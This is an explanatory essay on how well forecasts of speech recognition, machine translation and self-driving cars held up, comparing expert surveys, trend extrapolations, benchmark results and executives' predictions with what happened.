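The median predicted date for the events moved back 18 years between 1997 and 2009, while only 12 years passed. If the first answers had been right, each later survey should have found the events about six years closer. In all five surveys, the predicted date for voice control becoming as common in cars as power windows was nine to eleven years away. One respondent in 1997 answered every statement with "in 10 years" and added that this had been valid 25 years earlier and would stay valid for the next 25. Researchers with long careers were no more or less optimistic than newcomers.

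The share of "never" answers fell from 28% in 2009 to 2% in 2021. Moore and Marxer link this drop to Apple's release of the voice assistant Siri in 2011 and to deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers.

The researchers were probably candid, since the organisers of the 1997 workshop found their answers so negative that they decided not to publish them, for fear of putting off funders. The samples are a bigger problem. Just under half of attendees replied in 1997 and 2003. In 2021, only 21 people from a large online audience replied, so a few different answers could have moved that year's medians by years.

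### Which milestones arrived

The table sets the researchers' early answers beside what happened. Most of the actual dates come from Moore's timeline.

| Statement | Kind of milestone | Median in 1997 | Median in 2003 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most new PCs have dictation | product | 2000 | 2010 | 2007, with Windows Vista |
| Voice recognition is commonly available at home | product | 2007 | 2011 | 2015, when anyone could buy Amazon's Echo speaker |
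| Telephones translate between two speakers | product | not asked | 2030 | December 2014, with Skype Translator |
| Most telephone menus accept speech | widespread use | 2002 | 2008 | not by 2012, when 18% of call centres with such menus used it |
| People normally book flights by talking to a machine | widespread use | 2007 | 2010 | bypassed by the web |
| Transcription is as accurate as a person's | ability | 2020 | 2030 | 2016, on one benchmark |

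The 1997 researchers predicted dates that were too early for every product and for widespread use, but slightly too late for the one ability in the table. The 2003 group predicted dates that were much too late for both transcription and translation. Averaging all the predictions hides these errors because the early and late ones partly offset each other.

Speech systems could take flight bookings, but 41% of respondents in Moore and Marxer's 2016 paper said booking by voice would never be the norm. Respondents explained that the web had become a more convenient way to book. Callers also resisted spoken telephone menus, and in a 2009 survey by the consultancy Dimension Data, 40% of people said they avoided speech systems whenever possible. Yet attendees at the 1997 workshop had thought these menus were among the applications most likely to succeed, because companies wanted to cut costs and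 might leave callers no choice (Moore, 2005, *Results from a Survey of Attendees at ASRU 1997 and 2003*).

Some statements were also vague. In 2009 the median answer for when most new PCs would have dictation was 2015, although Microsoft had been including it in Windows for two years. The respondents may have been thinking of dictation that worked well, or that people used. Similarly, in 2015 they still dated translation to 2035, although Skype Translator was already free to download. They may have had good reason to be stricter about television captions. In 1997 they expected automatic captions to be pervasive by 2010, 13 years ahead (the published table misprints this as 3). Google introduced them on YouTube in 2009, but captioning a live broadcast is harder, and in 2021 the median for television was 2025.

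### Extrapolating the error rate

Researchers have long tested conversational speech recognition on Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone calls in which strangers discuss subjects such as sports and politics. In October 2016 a team at Microsoft reported an error rate of 5.9%, the same as that of the professional transcribers it had hired for the same recordings. Researchers had previously cited a human rate of 4%, but their source was a "personal communication". Within months IBM measured a human rate of 5.1%, slightly better than its own system's 5.5%, according to Speech Technology's *IBM Speech Recognition Nears Human Rate*. Microsoft then cut its errors by about 12%, reaching 5.1% in August 2017.

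Around 2003, a forecaster extrapolating trends to predict this event could have chosen among several rates of progress. Deng and Huang (2004), in *Speech Recognition Challenges in Adoption*, calculated that errors had fallen by about 10% a year since 1988 in tests run by DARPA, the US military research agency. Church (2004), in *Speech and Language Processing*, compared speech recognition with Moore's law and estimated that errors fell tenfold per decade, or about 21% a year. In 2002, DARPA had begun a programme that aimed to cut errors on telephone conversations by more than 25% a year.

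Machines then got 30% to 40% of the words in such conversations wrong. If the error rate was 35% in 2003, the number of years needed to reach 5.9% is ln(35/5.9) divided by −ln(1 − yearly reduction). With a 10% yearly reduction, that is 1.78/0.105, or about 17 years.

| Basis for the forecast | Predicted date | Time ratio, if the event came in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA's goal of 25% a year | 2009 | 2.1 |
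| Church's factor of ten per decade | 2011 | 1.7 |
| The 10% a year that Deng and Huang measured | 2020 | 0.8 |
| Median answer in the 2003 survey | 2030 | 0.5 |

Only the measured trend gives a time ratio between 0.7 and 1.3, and it does so for any starting rate between 30% and 40%. But a forecaster in 2003 would probably have used the old human rate of 4%, which gives a predicted date of 2024 and a ratio of 0.6. Extrapolation therefore did better than the researchers only if the forecaster used the slow, measured rate instead of the faster ones.

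The measured trend was also partly lucky, because errors fell slowly for a decade and then quickly for five years, which happened to average out close to the long-term trend. *Whatever Happened to Voice Recognition?*, a post on the programming blog Coding Horror, complained that accuracy had stuck at 80% in 2001 and that more data and computing power had made no difference. In 2010 readers of the technology site Slashdot were discussing an essay on the death of speech recognition. The next year Microsoft used deep neural networks to reach an error rate of 18.5% on Switchboard, a third lower than older methods achieved. The error rate then fell by about 20% a year, which is Church's rate, to reach 5.9% in 2016.

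DARPA's programme shows how far off a forecast could be if it assumed the wrong rate of progress. The programme aimed to cut the error rate to between 5% and 10% in five years, but the agency cancelled it in 2005, about halfway through. Google and IBM announced error rates of 8% on conversational speech in 2015, 13 years after the programme began.

### Why the experts moved the wrong way

The first survey, in 1997, gave the best forecast of when computers would reach human-level transcription. Its median respondent expected this to take 23 years, and it took 19. Respondents in 2009 expected it to take 26 more years, but it took seven. Respondents in 2015 expected it to take 15, but it took about one. The researchers knew more each time, but they seem to have assumed that the slow progress of the 2000s would continue.

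Experts outside the surveys were surprised too. In 2014 Xuedong Huang, Microsoft's chief speech scientist, and his co-authors described matching human speech recognition in everyday situations as a goal for the next 40 years. In January 2016 he expected parity within three years, and by August 2017 he was claiming it had been reached. His colleague Harry Shum told Speech Technology, in *Speech Recognition Nears Human Accuracy*, that even five years earlier he would not have thought the 2016 result possible.

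The researchers had also underestimated how much their methods could change. In 2003, 41% of respondents said most systems would never abandon hidden Markov models. Fred Jelinek, who had led IBM's speech research, had compared these models in 1996 to "the wheel, the building crane or silicon". By 2021 nobody answered "never", and the median predicted date for dropping the models had moved from 2040 to 2025.

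Church noticed that data-driven methods had dominated in the 1950s and again in the 1990s. Assuming a 40-year cycle, he suggested that theories of language would return to favour in the 2010s. Instead, deep learning, which relies on data more heavily than earlier methods, took hold that decade.

The other forecast extended a curve of errors against training data. *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Moore, 2003) found that errors fell by a roughly constant amount each time the hours of recorded speech multiplied by ten. At that rate, reaching almost zero errors would take between 600,000 and 10 million hours, or the speech a person hears in 4 to 70 lifetimes. Moore concluded that researchers needed a better method more than they needed more data. He was right, since Microsoft's 2016 system learned from only about 2,000 hours of telephone speech,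 although its 5.9% error rate is still far from zero.

### What the benchmark left out

Whether machines reached human level in 2016 depends on the test. In *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved* (2017), the speech researcher Awni Hannun noted that the Switchboard test consists of only 40 telephone conversations between native English speakers. In *The History of Speech Recognition to the Year 2030* (2021), Hannun wrote that machines had passed human error rates on the two most popular benchmarks but that people still understood speech better in most settings. Respondents to the 2021 survey presumably agreed, since they put human-level accuracy at 2030. On a stricter test with accents and background noise, like the one AI researchers were asked about in a 2016 survey, the date of 2020 given in 1997 may have been too early, and 2030 may yet prove right.

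Hannun's explanation revives part of Pierce's argument. Hannun thought recognisers were already doing almost as well as anyone could on short clips heard out of context, so further progress would have to come from using context, such as the topic, what the speakers had said earlier, and their faces. Pierce was wrong that machines would need such knowledge to transcribe a telephone call well, but he had identified what they would still lack once they could.

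Hannun then made a mistake much like the one in the surveys. He predicted that voice assistants would improve "incrementally, not fundamentally" by 2030, because he did not expect computers to master long conversations or questions on arbitrary subjects by then. Within three years of his prediction, people were having open-ended spoken conversations with ChatGPT.

### Gates, Kurzweil and the keyboard

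Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, made forecasts about all three kinds of milestone. In a 1995 book, quoted in a database of predictions at Elon University, he said computers would be able to decipher an arbitrary sentence within ten years. By 1997 dictation programs could transcribe such a sentence, with plenty of errors, though by "decipher" he may have meant understanding it. In 2004 he said speech would be in every device within ten years. By 2014 Apple, Google and Microsoft all offered voice assistants on phones, so he was roughly right about phones but not about every device. In 2008 he expected spoken internet searches to outnumber typed ones within five years. They still don't, so the time ratio is at least 3.7.

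Kurzweil's record on speech is also mixed. In 1999 he predicted that by 2009 people would create most text by dictation and commonly use translating telephones. The median answers in the 2003 survey of researchers were 2030 for translation and 2100 for dictation, and 47% said the dictation prediction would never come true. Skype Translator arrived about five years after Kurzweil's date and 16 years before the researchers' date, so he was closer on translation, at least if the test is whether the technology existed rather than whether people commonly used it. He was badly wrong about dictation, and the researchers' doubts were justified.

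Kurzweil and the researchers both predicted well when deaf people would have pocket devices that turn speech into text, if Moore and Marxer have Kurzweil's date right. They list his prediction as 2019, the year Google released a phone app that does this, and the researchers' median was 2020. But Moore's timeline puts Kurzweil's prediction of listening machines under 2009, which would make it ten years too early.

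Deng and Huang argued in 2004 that error rates "override all other issues" in getting people to use speech recognition, since a low enough rate would make the remaining design problems easy. That has not held for dictation. By 2016, researchers at Stanford had found that speech recognition outperformed people typing, yet most people kept typing. In another study that year, only 3% of iPhone owners felt comfortable using Siri in public. Survey respondents also mentioned privacy, and one said that people are often not very good at composing clear sentences aloud. Many participants in the 1997 workshop were sure that most PCs would come with dictation, but wondered how many people would choose to use it.

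## Machine translation

Machine translation has no simple measure of accuracy like the word error rate. Two good translators rarely translate a sentence the same way, so a grader can't just count the words that differ from a correct answer. Forecasters have had to rely on demonstrations, expert opinion and, more recently, the time professionals spend correcting machine translations.

### The 1954 demonstration

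On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences onto cards, and an IBM 701 computer printed English translations within seconds. According to *Electronic Translation* (1954), a report in the *Journal of the Franklin Institute*, the Georgetown University linguist Léon Dostert predicted that "five, perhaps three years hence" machines might well be converting meaning "in important functional areas of several languages". He cautioned that nobody could yet put in a Russian book and get out an English one, but he estimated that scientific and technical writing might need as many as 100 rules, compared with the six used in the demonstration.

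*The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) describes how the system translated Russian into English. Its dictionary held 250 words and word endings, each with at most two English equivalents and a code that indicated which rule to apply. For example, the Russian stem *ugl-* could mean "angle" or "coal", so a rule made the computer check the ending that followed and print "angle" for *-a* and "coal" for *-ya*. Another rule swapped two neighbouring words, so that *gyeneral mayor* came out as "major general".

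The linguists had chosen the sentences, the dictionary and the codes together. Most of the 60 or so sentences followed a few patterns from organic chemistry, such as "They prepare TNT out of coal". None contained a negative, a question or a subordinate clause. The journalists preferred the more varied sentences, such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech", but the linguists had written codes especially for those. The demonstration therefore showed that a computer could follow translation rules, but it provided almost no evidence that the rules would work on sentences the linguists had not prepared.

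A small vocabulary also hides the main difficulty, which is choosing the right translation for each word. If each of ten words in a sentence has two possible translations, the computer must choose among 1,024 combinations. With five each, there are almost ten million, and the clue to the right one may be several sentences away. When Georgetown received money for a full-scale project in 1956, its researchers studied the 1954 coding for a few months and then abandoned it.

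Dostert called the experiment "a Kitty Hawk of electronic translation", after the place where the Wright brothers first flew. The comparison implied that engineers only had to improve a machine that already worked. Unlike later aircraft, which kept the Wrights' basic approach to lift and control, later translation systems did not keep Dostert's rules. Hutchins thinks Dostert was also optimistic in public because he wanted to attract research funding, which he did.

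### Bar-Hillel and the ALPAC report

The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, one of the first full-time researchers in machine translation, argued in 1960 that fully automatic, high-quality translation was impossible. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a story about a boy looking for his toy box. A human translator knows that "pen" means a playpen here, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. No dictionary or grammar contains that fact, so a machine would need something like an encyclopaedia of everyday knowledge. Bar-Hillel thought the idea of supplying one too fanciful to discuss, and he advised researchers to design systems that shared the work with people.

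In 1964, the US agencies funding the research set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce, the Bell Labs engineer who criticised speech recognition in 1969. The committee's 1966 report, summarised in Hutchins's *ALPAC* (1996), found "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". When Georgetown tried to produce useful output in 1962, people had to correct it, and the result took slightly longer and cost more than human translation. Readers took about twice as long to read uncorrected machine output as a good human translation.

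The committee also saw little need for machine translation. One government service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. The committee did recommend computer aids for translators, such as specialised glossaries.

ALPAC used the 1954 demonstration, which Dostert had treated as the start of a trend, as evidence of decline. To show how little the field had achieved, it printed sentences from the demonstration beside recent machine translations, which were harder to read. Hutchins considers the comparison seriously flawed, because the 1954 system could handle only the sentences its makers had prepared.

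Substantial US funding stopped for about 20 years. Hutchins notes that the report was not the only cause, since Georgetown's funding had already ended in 1963. He also notes that a few American projects continued into the 1970s. Researchers in Europe and Japan carried on.

### Scoring the optimists and the pessimists

Dostert's later date was 1959. Georgetown had working systems at two research laboratories by about 1963, which gives a time ratio of about 1.8 if rough translations of scientific papers count. If the public had to be able to use the technology, the date is 1997, when the search engine AltaVista launched the free translation website Babel Fish, and the ratio is 8.6. Babel Fish used Systran, a program whose creator had worked on the Georgetown project.

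ALPAC gave no date, so it has no time ratio. It was right that useful translation without human correction was not close. Its word "predictable" is also defensible, because the methods that later worked were not yet in use. Around 1990, researchers from IBM's speech recognition group built a system that learned from the Canadian parliament's records in English and French, without rules written by linguists. Neural networks began to replace such statistical systems in the mid-2010s. The committee judged machine translation by the rule-based systems of 1966, so it could not have predicted when either change would come.

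The cut in funding may have helped ALPAC's forecast come true. But work in Europe and Japan did not produce a breakthrough in the 1970s either, and the later methods needed far more digital text and computing power than anyone had at the time.

Bar-Hillel was right that good translation requires knowledge of the world, but he was wrong to rule out a machine that had it. Current language models can usually tell that a pen holding a toy box is a playpen. They learned such facts by training on enormous amounts of text, without anyone writing them an encyclopaedia. If "impossible" means a probability of zero, his log score becomes minus infinity as soon as one machine translates to a high standard unaided. But his forecast was good practical advice for about half a century. A forecaster in 1960 who had said "not for 50 years" would have scored far better than either Bar-Hillel or Dostert.

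### A trend in editing time

Translated, an Italian translation company, uses an online editor to record how long its freelancers take to correct machine translations. This "time to edit", measured in seconds per word, can be extrapolated. *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI* describes a 2022 analysis of more than two billion edits by 136,000 freelancers. The average fell from about 3.5 seconds a word in 2015 to about 2 in 2022. Checking a colleague's translation that needs no changes takes about 1 second a word.

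The company extended the trend as a straight line, falling by 0.21 seconds a year and reaching 1 second around 2027. But the same two figures fit a curve on which the gap between machine and human work shrinks by a constant percentage each year. The gap fell from 2.5 seconds in 2015 to 1 second in 2022, so on that curve it halves about every 5.3 years.

| Year | Straight line (seconds a word) | Gap halves every 5.3 years (seconds a word) |
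|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2027 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 2032 | below zero | 1.3 |

The straight line can't hold for long, since it predicts that editing will take no time by 2031. The curve never reaches 1 second, but it comes within a tenth of a second of it around 2040. Translated found the trend "surprisingly linear", which supports the straight line as a description of those years. But the line and the curve differ by less than 0.2 seconds in the middle of the period, so a little noise could make either look right. The company suggests that each further gain requires exponentially more resources, and that these were available because computing power, data and algorithms all grew exponentially. If so, the 2027 date depends on that growth continuing.

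These are a vendor's own figures, and its choice of data affects the result. The analysis left out sentences that needed no edits, which should become more common as machines improve. The average therefore increasingly covers only the harder sentences and may understate progress. The analysis also left out sentences that took more than ten seconds a word, and it covered only English, French, German, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese. Machines have plenty of text to learn from in those languages, so a date based on this trend is weak evidence for Icelandic or Kazakh. The result also depends on who does the editing. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) found that neither language-technology experts nor translators needed to change much, but that the experts changed considerably more.

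The technology behind the trend has also changed. The most recent data in the 2022 analysis came mainly from ModernMT, a dedicated translation engine. Alconost's *Best LLM for Translation in 2026* (2026), which uses the localisation company's own quality scores, puts three general-purpose language models at the top and ModernMT in the bottom half, a gap it says did not exist in 2023. Translated now has a newer service, Lara, and Lara Translate's *Gemini vs GPT for translation in 2026* bases its advice to businesses on the results of an independent annual competition.

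### Have machines matched human translators?

In March 2018, Microsoft announced that its system had matched professional translators on Chinese news translated into English. Two groups of researchers disputed this within months. Samuel Läubli and his colleagues found that professional translators judging accuracy had no clear preference when they saw one sentence at a time, but favoured the human versions when they saw whole articles. Antonio Toral and his colleagues pointed out that half of the Chinese test sentences were themselves translations from English, which made them easier to translate back. On text originally written in Chinese, human translators still did better.

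The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has since changed its competition in response to both problems, and recent tests use original texts and show judges the surrounding document. In *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024), human translations were in the top group for 7 of 11 language pairs. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), they were in it for 6 of 15. Professional translators marked the errors in each passage and gave it a score from 0 to 100. The table shows their average scores for translations from English into eight languages.

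| Translated into | Human translator | Best machine |
|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 |
| Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 |
| Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 |
| Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 |
| Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 |
| Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 |
| Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 |

A forecast that machines would "match human translators" by 2025 was therefore right for Russian and wrong for Icelandic. For Maasai, the machine technically won, but the judges considered both translations nearly worthless. Even the clear wins call for some caution, because a single judge scored all the Czech translations and the judges of Chinese agreed only weakly with one another. The human translators were professionals, but nobody revised their work as carefully as a publisher or court might.

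The 2025 scores also varied with the type of text. The best systems generally did worst on speech, partly because they worked from automatic transcripts that contained mistakes. For Estonian, the top score was 71 on speech and 97 on fiction. The fiction score doesn't show that machines have mastered literature, because the English fiction came from one amateur story and judges who mark errors may miss a dull style.

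WMT (2026) announced 23 language pairs for 2026, many of them without any human translation for comparison. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the judges' scores for 16 of those pairs and found that human translation from scratch came first overall. But people had competed in only six of the 16, including Estonian, Icelandic and Japanese, where they had also won in 2025. That selection may partly explain why they came first.

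Speech remained the hardest material for machines to translate in 2026. Human translators scored about 83 on speech and 84 on everything else. Kanojia and colleagues also entered translations that an automatic procedure had chosen from the output of seven models, and these scored 69 and 80 on the same passages. The gap on speech arose partly because the procedure often chose the work of weaker models. Still, the speech scores are more relevant than the overall average for forecasting a good translating telephone.

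WMT's organisers have made the test harder as machines have improved, for instance by picking texts that a program predicts will be difficult. When machines reach human level therefore depends on which year's test is used, as well as on the language.

### Automatic judges

Judging translations by hand is slow, so developers often score them with a program instead, and a forecaster who wants a long data series might do the same. These automatic scores can disagree with human judges. In 2025 a system called Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first on automatic scores for all but one language pair, but human judges usually placed it lower. Its developers had trained it to do well on similar automatic scores. In 2026 another automatic judge, described in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), gave human translation from scratch an average rank of 13.3, although human judges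 put it first. *REBEAL* (2026) has the subtitle "Human References Are No Longer the Best Translation, and Metrics Do Not Notice", but the 2026 human scores suggest that this is too sweeping.

When Kanojia and colleagues used automatic scores to choose translations from English into Kazakh, the winner for 54 of 198 documents was in the wrong language, nearly always Russian. The scoring programs gave high scores to fluent text without checking its language. Human scores are inconsistent too. In *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026), ten annotators scored the same translations, and their scores for a given translation had a typical spread of about 16 points out of 100. Averaging over hundreds of passages reduces that noise, but it does not remove a scoring program's consistent errors.

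### Use came before quality

By 2016, Google reported that more than 500 million people used its free translation service, which still used the statistical method. Everyday machine translation therefore became widespread before it matched professional translators, the reverse of the order for the microwave oven.

ALPAC calculated that human translation was cheaper than uncorrected machine output for documents with more than about 20 readers, counting the extra time readers needed for the machine version. For documents with fewer readers, the machine was cheaper. Someone who wants the gist of a foreign web page or a message from a relative is usually the only reader and would rarely hire a translator. ALPAC missed this market because it considered only the needs of US scientists and government agencies.

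Free services also don't always use the best technology. On the 2026 WMT texts, Tencent's automatic judge gave 67 out of 100 to Microsoft Translator and 89 to the language model GPT-6.1 Sol. A forecaster who judged the state of the art by a familiar translation app could be several years behind.

Machines have changed professional translators' jobs more than they have removed them. When ALPAC asked 22 translators to correct machine output, eight found it harder than translating, eight found it easier and six saw no difference. Correcting machine output is now routine for Translated's freelancers, and WMT encouraged the people preparing its 2026 human translations to do the same. In 2022 Translated counted about 50 errors per thousand words in machine output, ten after a professional had corrected it and five after a second check. Uncorrected output is good enough for a traveller reading a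 menu, but a company signing a contract would probably pay for both checks.

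## Self-driving cars

An executive at Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving project, argues in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that mistakes are less acceptable in driving than in tasks like translating web pages. Even the best AI models still make things up, and a car that misreads a junction can't undo the mistake by trying again.

Forecasters used three comparisons to predict timelines for self-driving cars. Company executives compared the cars with consumer electronics and software, which had spread within a few years. Engineers compared gains in the cars' reliability with the steady exponential improvement of computer chips. Transport planners compared the cars with earlier car technologies, which had taken decades to reach most cars.

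Forecasters meant different things by "self-driving car". Engineers divide automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. A Level 4 car needs nobody ready to take over, but it works only in certain areas or weather. A Level 5 car can drive anywhere, and no company claims to have one. Google sent a blind man through Austin alone in one of its cars in October 2015. Waymo opened a robotaxi service, with no human driver in the car, to the public in some suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020 and in San Francisco in June 2024.

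### Dates borrowed from consumer electronics

Todd Litman runs the Victoria Transport Policy Institute, a Canadian research organisation. In *Autonomous Vehicle Implementation Predictions* (2026), he observes that most optimistic forecasts come from people with a financial interest in the industry, who draw on experience with digital cameras, smartphones and personal computers.

Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, gave the best-known date. MyJoyOnline's *Google wants self drive cars by 2020* reports that he told a TED conference in 2015 that his eldest son, then 11, would be old enough to take a driving test in about four and a half years, and that his team aimed to make the test unnecessary. Google repeated the aim that July in *Q&A with Chris Urmson, Head of the Self-Driving Car Project* (2015). It was more an ambition than a forecast, but the MyJoyOnline headline shows that people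 heard it as a 2020 date.

Many others in the industry made similar promises. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reproduces 20 predictions that executives had made by 2017. Brooks judged that none of the 18 due by the end of 2025 had come true. The executives were competing for the same investors and customers, so their errors are closer to one shared mistake than to 18 independent ones. Brooks does not count services that rely on remote helpers, so a more lenient grader might mark one or two as correct.

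In April 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Brooks records that the investor Kai-Fu Lee strongly doubted this. Tesla's taxi service in Austin began in 2025 with about 30 cars, each with an employee in the front passenger seat.

By then Urmson had become much more cautious. Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?* quotes a June 2019 interview he gave after leaving Google to found the self-driving company Aurora. He expected driverless cars in a handful of cities in about five to ten years, and everywhere in about 30 to 50. Waymo was in three cities at the end of 2024 and five at the end of 2025, so the first estimate was good. Nobody can check the second before 2049. Because Urmson had a company to promote, such a distant date is more likely to be his real opinion.

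His two estimates differ by decades because one was for the product and the other was for widespread use. The 2015 remark combined the two, since a teenager can do without a licence only if driverless cars are available almost everywhere he wants to go.

### A Moore's law for reliability

Also in 2019, Edwin Olson, who runs the self-driving shuttle company May Mobility, applied trend extrapolation to safety. California requires companies to report each disengagement during testing. VentureBeat's *California DMV releases latest batch of autonomous vehicle disengagement reports* gives the official definition, which covers cases where the technology fails or where safety requires the test driver to take control immediately. Waymo (2019) reported that its cars had driven 11,017 miles per disengagement in 2018. American drivers cover roughly 100 million miles per road death. Miles per disengagement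 would have to double log₂(100,000,000 ÷ 11,017), or about 13, times to reach that figure. At Olson's estimate of one doubling every 16 months, this would take 17 and a half years, until 2036.

The 16 months is the least certain input. Waymo's *Accelerating pace of learning* (2017) reports 0.8 disengagements per thousand miles for 2015 and 0.2 for 2016, or about 1,250 and 5,000 miles per disengagement. Government Technology's *Self Driving Cars See Less Human Intervention in California* reports 5,595 miles per disengagement for Waymo in 2017, and also gives figures for Cruise, the self-driving company owned by General Motors (GM). The predicted date depends on which years and which company the forecaster picks.

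| Data behind the trend | Months per doubling | Year the trend reaches 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise, 2017 to 2018 | 6 | 2025 |
| Waymo, 2015 to 2018 | 11 | 2031 |
| Waymo, 2017 to 2018 | 12 | 2032 |
| Olson's estimate | 16 | 2036 |
| Waymo, 2016 to 2018 | 21 | 2042 |

Farmer and Lafond's formula for errors in cost forecasts, applied to only three yearly changes as uneven as Waymo's, gives a typical error of roughly seven years in the date. In December 2024, GM closed the company with the fastest trend in the table.

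Disengagements are also a poor measure of safety. Companies report their own figures, and Axios' *By the numbers* (2019) warns against comparing them. According to Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019), teams differ in what they report. A company can improve its figures by testing on easier roads. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) points out that human supervision is imperfect, so some disengagements are unnecessary and some necessary ones never happen. The paper fitted reliability models to 51 months of Waymo's data and got better forecasts after correcting for errors in the models' earlier predictions.

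The measure is also unavailable once the test driver leaves. The nearest substitute is how often a car stops for help from Waymo's remote staff. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 4.9 such stops per thousand miles, or about one every 200 miles. This figure can't be added to the old curve, because a stationary car asking for advice is a much smaller problem than a moving car whose driver has to grab the wheel. Combining the two would make Waymo's cars appear about 50 times worse than in 2018.

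The comparison with road deaths causes the largest error. Most disengagements would not have ended in a crash, and nobody knows what proportion would have killed someone. If it is one in 100, Olson's rate of improvement gives 2027 instead of 2036, and if it is one in 1,000, 2023.

The crash data support the earlier dates, at least for serious injuries. Ride AI's *Doctors for AVs* cites a peer-reviewed 2025 study that covered 56.7 million driverless miles and found 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had. Waymo's own figures for 170 million miles show 92% fewer serious-injury crashes. Waymo supplied the data, and its safety website compares its cars with people driving on surface streets, so neither result covers all driving. But the gap is so wide that modest flaws in the comparison would not close it. Waymo reached human safety on this measure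 about ten years earlier than Olson's curve projected.

A more elaborate reliability model did worse. Perrone (2025), in *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines*, assumes that the rate of fatal failures falls as a power of the miles driven:

deaths per mile = α × *s* × (miles driven)^(−β)

Here α is the starting failure rate, *s* the number of deaths per fatal failure and β the speed of learning. Perrone, who runs a self-driving company, illustrates the formula with α = 0.01, *s* = 2 and β between 0.3 and 0.5. Even with β = 0.5, a fleet would have to drive four trillion miles, more than all Americans drive in a year, to get down to one death per 100 million miles. It would kill more than 500 people in its first 200 million miles. Waymo passed 200 million miles in 2026 with far fewer deaths. Perrone's numbers were only an illustration, and he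 notes that learning can speed up, but a formula this sensitive to guessed inputs can justify almost any date.

Perrone also argues from computing power. Near-exact planning around dozens of moving objects would need about 10¹⁶ operations a second, and cars had about 10¹³. If computing power doubled every two and a half years, closing that gap would take 25 years. He says driving in restricted areas needs far less. As with Go, the estimate assumes a method that engineers did not have to use.

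### How earlier car technologies spread

Litman has been making forecasts from the history of cars for more than a decade, so one edition can be checked against another. In *Ready or waiting?*, Litman (2014) reasoned that a new vehicle technology starts out expensive and imperfect, then takes two to five decades to go from first sale to saturation. Automatic transmissions took nearly five decades. Hybrids, which he also used as a comparison, went on sale in the late 1990s and were still a minority of new American cars 25 years later.

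Fleet turnover adds a second delay. Cars last so long that a new feature normally takes about 30 years to reach 90% of those on the road. Americans own about 260 million cars and buy about 16 million new ones a year, so even if every new car sold from tomorrow were self-driving, about half the fleet still would not be eight years later. Newer cars are driven more, which shortens the delay a little. Litman noted that vehicles more than ten years old made up about half the fleet but covered only about 20% of the miles.

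| | 2014 article | April 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Fully self-driving cars go on sale | around 2020 | late 2020s |
| Half of new cars drive themselves | 2040s | 2045 |
| Half of all cars drive themselves | 2050s | 2060 |

Litman's predicted date for self-driving cars going on sale slipped by about eight years, while his date for them reaching half of new car sales hardly moved. The gap between the two dates therefore shrank from 20–30 years to about 17. Litman has not explained why the cars should spread faster than he first expected. Applying his 2014 intervals to a sale date in the late 2020s would put half of new sales in the 2050s.

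The comparison with automatic transmissions could not predict when self-driving cars would first be sold, because it covers only what happens after that. Litman assumed a date of 2020, "for argument's sake", and so made the same mistake as the executives he criticised. Some other sceptics predicted dates that were too late. In a comment printed with the article, the consultant Jack Opiola wrote that cars able to drive themselves in congested city centres were "a lifetime away", but San Francisco had them within about ten years.

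Policy can also greatly change the speed of adoption. Brooks reports that battery electric cars made up less than 8.5% of American sales in the first nine months of 2025, but 89% of Norwegian sales in 2024, largely because Norway taxes petrol cars heavily. The history of a single technology can therefore suggest different timelines depending on the country.

Litman's figures also describe cars that households own, but the driverless cars that arrived are taxis. A taxi company can put new cars on the road without waiting for anyone to scrap an old one, and each taxi serves many people a day. In the 2026 edition, Litman expects shared driverless cars to become widely available by the 2030s, well before private ones.

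### Christiano's bets

In *Self driving car bets*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes betting at even odds in early 2016 that self-driving taxis would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. He made about a dozen similar bets, because people in technology, universities and the car industry all thought he was too optimistic. He lost the bets. The first service that might have met his standard was in Phoenix in 2022.

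When he conceded, he gave a new median of two and a half years, or about January 2026, for members of the public to be able to hail a driverless car in ten of the 50 largest US cities. In spring 2026 he noted that Waymo's website listed 11 cities, all among the 50 largest, though he thought a few still had waiting lists. The milestone came a few months later than his median. For a stricter version, in which the service could handle more than half of the commutes in each city, his median was about January 2027.

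He concluded that deployment had been faster than most technical people expected in 2016. An even-odds bet depends on only one date, so his opponents won without having to predict a date themselves. Someone who gave the event a 10% chance by 2023 would have had a better log score than he did (−0.11 against −0.69). Someone who said it would take 20 years would have won the same money with a forecast much further from the truth.

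### Brooks's dates and the remote helpers

Brooks published his predictions on 1 January 2018, and most of them gave the earliest year in which something could happen. Such a forecast is wrong only if the event happens before that year, so a forecaster can avoid being wrong by naming distant years.

| Brooks's prediction | No earlier than | Outcome, if remote helpers are allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops and limited hours | 2021 | San Francisco by 2023 |
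| The same over a wider area in ten major cities, with cars that people also drive | 2025 | ten cities in 2026, but not with dual-use cars |
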